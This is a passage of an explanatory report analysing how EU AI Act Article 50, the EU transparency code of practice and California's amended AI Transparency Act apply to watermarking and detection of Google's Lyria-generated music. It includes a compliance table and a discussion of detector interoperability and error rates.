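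### Article 50 and when it applies

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The technology must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art (quoted in Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

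The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as a company that develops an AI system and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. This definition covers Google when it offers Lyria in the Gemini app. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the AI Act means.

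Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus had given older systems more time to meet the marking duty. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December, while newer ones had to comply at once. The European Commission (2026) gives the same December date for marking and detection. All systems, old and new, have therefore had to comply since 2 December.

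Google launched Lyria 3 in February, so it had the extra four months to comply. The deadline for Lyria 3.5 is less clear, because the model reached Flow Music four days before the cut-off and the Gemini app a month after it. Google had to comply from the September release if the app with a new music model counts as a new system, but had until December if it counts as an update to an old one. The difference matters little for the watermark, which Google has promised in Lyria's tracks throughout, but it could matter for other duties on songs that people made that autumn.

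According to the law firm Cobalt, providers don't have to mark content that was circulating before 2 August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. William Fry, another law firm, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

Article 50(4) separately requires a noticeable label on deepfakes, which resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This duty falls on deployers, the businesses, other organisations and professionals that use an AI system. For sound without pictures, the label must be an audible disclaimer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). An advertiser who used Lyria to imitate Taylor Swift's voice would probably need this disclaimer, and Google's watermark would not replace it,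 as PPC Land points out. The sock song imitates nobody, so its maker could probably release it without telling listeners that its vocals are AI-generated.

A streaming service that only distributes other people's songs is not a deployer either. The Commission strongly encourages such services to preserve the marks, but Article 50 doesn't make them liable if they don't.

### What the code of practice adds

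Article 50 leaves much of the technical detail open, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in final form on 10 June. The European Commission explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show individual national authorities that their own measures are adequate. But signing the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

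Google signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) was concerned that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse people. This concern is reasonable for visible labels but barely applies to a watermark that nobody hears.

Bontcheva and colleagues write that in most cases no single marking technique can meet all four requirements in Article 50(2). Signatories to the Code must therefore put at least two layers of marking in audio. One is an inaudible watermark, and the other is digitally signed, time-stamped metadata that states whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, writes that only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, meets the description.

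The clearest difference between the Code and what Google has promised for songs from the Gemini app is that Google documents the watermark but has not clearly promised signed metadata.

Missing credentials wouldn't prove a breach, because a signatory may use a single technique if it can show that this works at least as well as the required layers. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it can use documented internal tests as evidence, subject to review by the authorities. Google would struggle to show this for SynthID alone, because interoperability is one of the four requirements and outsiders can't read the watermark without Google's help.

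Signatories must also provide a detector, in principle free of charge. Freshfields adds that journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society groups and several kinds of public authority must get free access with no limit on volume.

### What California requires

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. The state later postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The original rules then lasted less than two months. They covered providers whose AI systems had more than a million monthly users or visitors. Those providers had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users an optional visible one, and supply a free detection tool, according to TechInformed.

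On 30 September a new law, SB 1000, changed these duties, effective immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed both the user threshold and the optional visible label. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Google was far above the old threshold, with 950 million monthly Gemini app users by the second quarter of 2026, so removing it matters more for small music generators.

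CalMatters (2026) reproduces the new text. The hidden disclosure must convey five facts, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the provider's checking tool, and comply with recognised industry standards or be interoperable with them. As in Europe, the provider must include it only as far as is technically feasible.

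Minor modifications, such as converting a file or removing background noise, are exempt. If a singer uses a Google AI tool only to remove the hiss from an old demo, the cleaned-up file doesn't need an AI disclosure. This should keep some human recordings from looking AI-made when somebody checks them.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which would be serious for a start-up but not for Google. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

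Further duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027. The definition includes social media, file-sharing sites and search engines with more than two million monthly users. It probably covers YouTube, but it doesn't mention music streaming services.

### Google's measures beside these duties

| Duty | What Google offers for Lyria songs | Apparent position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-readable mark (EU) | SynthID watermark in every track | Met |
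| Signed metadata as a second layer (EU Code) | Probably on files from Google Cloud; no clear promise for the Gemini app | Unclear for the app |
| Free checking tool (EU Code and California) | Gemini app and SynthID Detector | Met |
| Unlimited checks for researchers, journalists and others (EU Code) | Daily limit on the public website; any separate access not researched | Unclear |
| Interoperable watermark detection by 2 February 2027 (EU Code) | SynthID Detector reads the marks of Google and three other companies | Partly in place, not yet due |
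| Effective, robust and reliable technology (EU) | No published error rates for audio | Evidence missing |
| Five facts in a hidden disclosure (California) | Message in the audio watermark undisclosed | Evidence missing |
| Disclosure extremely hard to remove (California) | Watermark designed to survive common edits; no published results | Evidence missing |
| Tool accepts a file or a link and works from outside the provider's website (California) | File uploads; checks also available in Chrome | Uploads met, the rest unclear |
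| No unnecessary personal information required (California) | Account with Google, Apple or OpenAI required | Unclear |

California law may or may not allow Google's sign-in rule. It lets providers place reasonable limits on a detection tool to prevent malicious use, and accounts help Google stop people from testing altered songs until the watermark disappears. But a provider can't demand more personal information than is strictly necessary, so Google would have to explain why a limit on anonymous checks wouldn't work.

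The five facts are a harder problem, because neither of Google's marks clearly satisfies all of California's conditions. Content Credentials can hold all five and follow an industry standard, but anyone can delete them. The watermark is harder to remove, but Google hasn't said whether the audio version carries a message.

A short identifier might be enough if it led to a permanent web page with the other facts. Kirovski and Malvar's system could fit at most about 30 bits into a 30-second track, which would distinguish roughly a billion songs. According to TechInformed, the C2PA standard allows something similar. If a file has lost its credentials, software can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a copy of them stored elsewhere. Google could do this for Lyria songs, but it doesn't seem to have announced that it does.

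The sample result from SynthID Detector labels a file "made or edited with Google AI". California law now requires the disclosure itself to show whether the file was made or edited with AI, and requires the checking tool to show any information it finds in the file about the AI system. If Google's audio mark contains the model's version or the date, the Detector should display them.

### Making the detectors work together

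California's tool only has to recognise its own provider's output. A listener with an unfamiliar song could use every such tool in turn and still not know whether to try another. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the EU Code's provider group as calling the two sets of rules "aligned", but on this point the Code goes further. Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, and Freshfields lists four ways to do it:

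- a standard API that sends each file to the relevant detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that a consortium of signatories runs and other companies can join
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

SynthID Detector looks most like the shared detector, since it reads marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as well as Google. But Google runs it, rather than a consortium. Of those three partners, only OpenAI was on the 18 November list of signatories to the Code's provider section (European Commission, 2026). Google might argue that its site serves the same purpose, or it might open the site to more companies before February.

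Sharing a technology doesn't by itself make detectors interoperable. Massin said Google was promoting "interoperable watermarking tools" with partners including ElevenLabs, but Google's own tools still appear unable to read ElevenLabs' marks.

A signpost could solve that without either company giving the other its secret key. The song would carry a second, simpler mark that anyone could read, pointing to ElevenLabs' detector. Anyone could also learn to remove or copy this mark, but removing it would leave the secret watermark in place, and copying it onto a human recording would only send listeners to a detector that should find nothing. The main drawback is that adding a second hidden signal to the music might degrade the sound. Putting the signpost in metadata would avoid that risk, but an ordinary file conversion could delete it.

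Even full compliance with the Code would leave large gaps for music, because Suno, Udio, ElevenLabs and Stability AI were not on the November list. Article 50 still applies to them if they offer their generators in the EU, and it requires interoperability as far as is technically feasible. But they haven't committed to the Code's February deadline, and an authority would have to judge whatever they do instead.

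Combining detectors also raises the overall false alarm rate, as does checking for several keys with one detector, so an error rate that is acceptable for one company's checker may be too high for a shared system.

### Reliability without published error rates

Article 50(2) requires reliable and robust technology but sets no numbers, and Google has published no error rates for SynthID in audio.

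Not publishing error rates isn't necessarily a breach, because Article 50(2) doesn't require providers to publish them. The Code provides for internal testing, so regulators may see results that the public never does. That may be enough for enforcement, but it doesn't help a musician who has to respond when a song is wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

The Code's promise of unlimited checks for independent researchers could change this. To show with 95% confidence that the detector flags fewer than one in 1,000 human recordings, a team would need to check about 3,000 human recordings without a single false flag. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample that large would produce at least one false flag about 95% of the time. With unlimited access instead of the Gemini app's daily limit, the team could finish quickly and then repeat the test on edited Lyria songs to see how many marks the detector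 misses.

Results for neural codecs would be the hardest to judge. Google could argue that the law requires only what is technically feasible, and the failures in Sony's benchmark would support that argument. But Chernin and Fetaya's speech watermark and MusicMark both remained detectable after several of these codecs. A regulator could reasonably ask Google to explain why SynthID couldn't do the same, or to provide test results showing that it already does.
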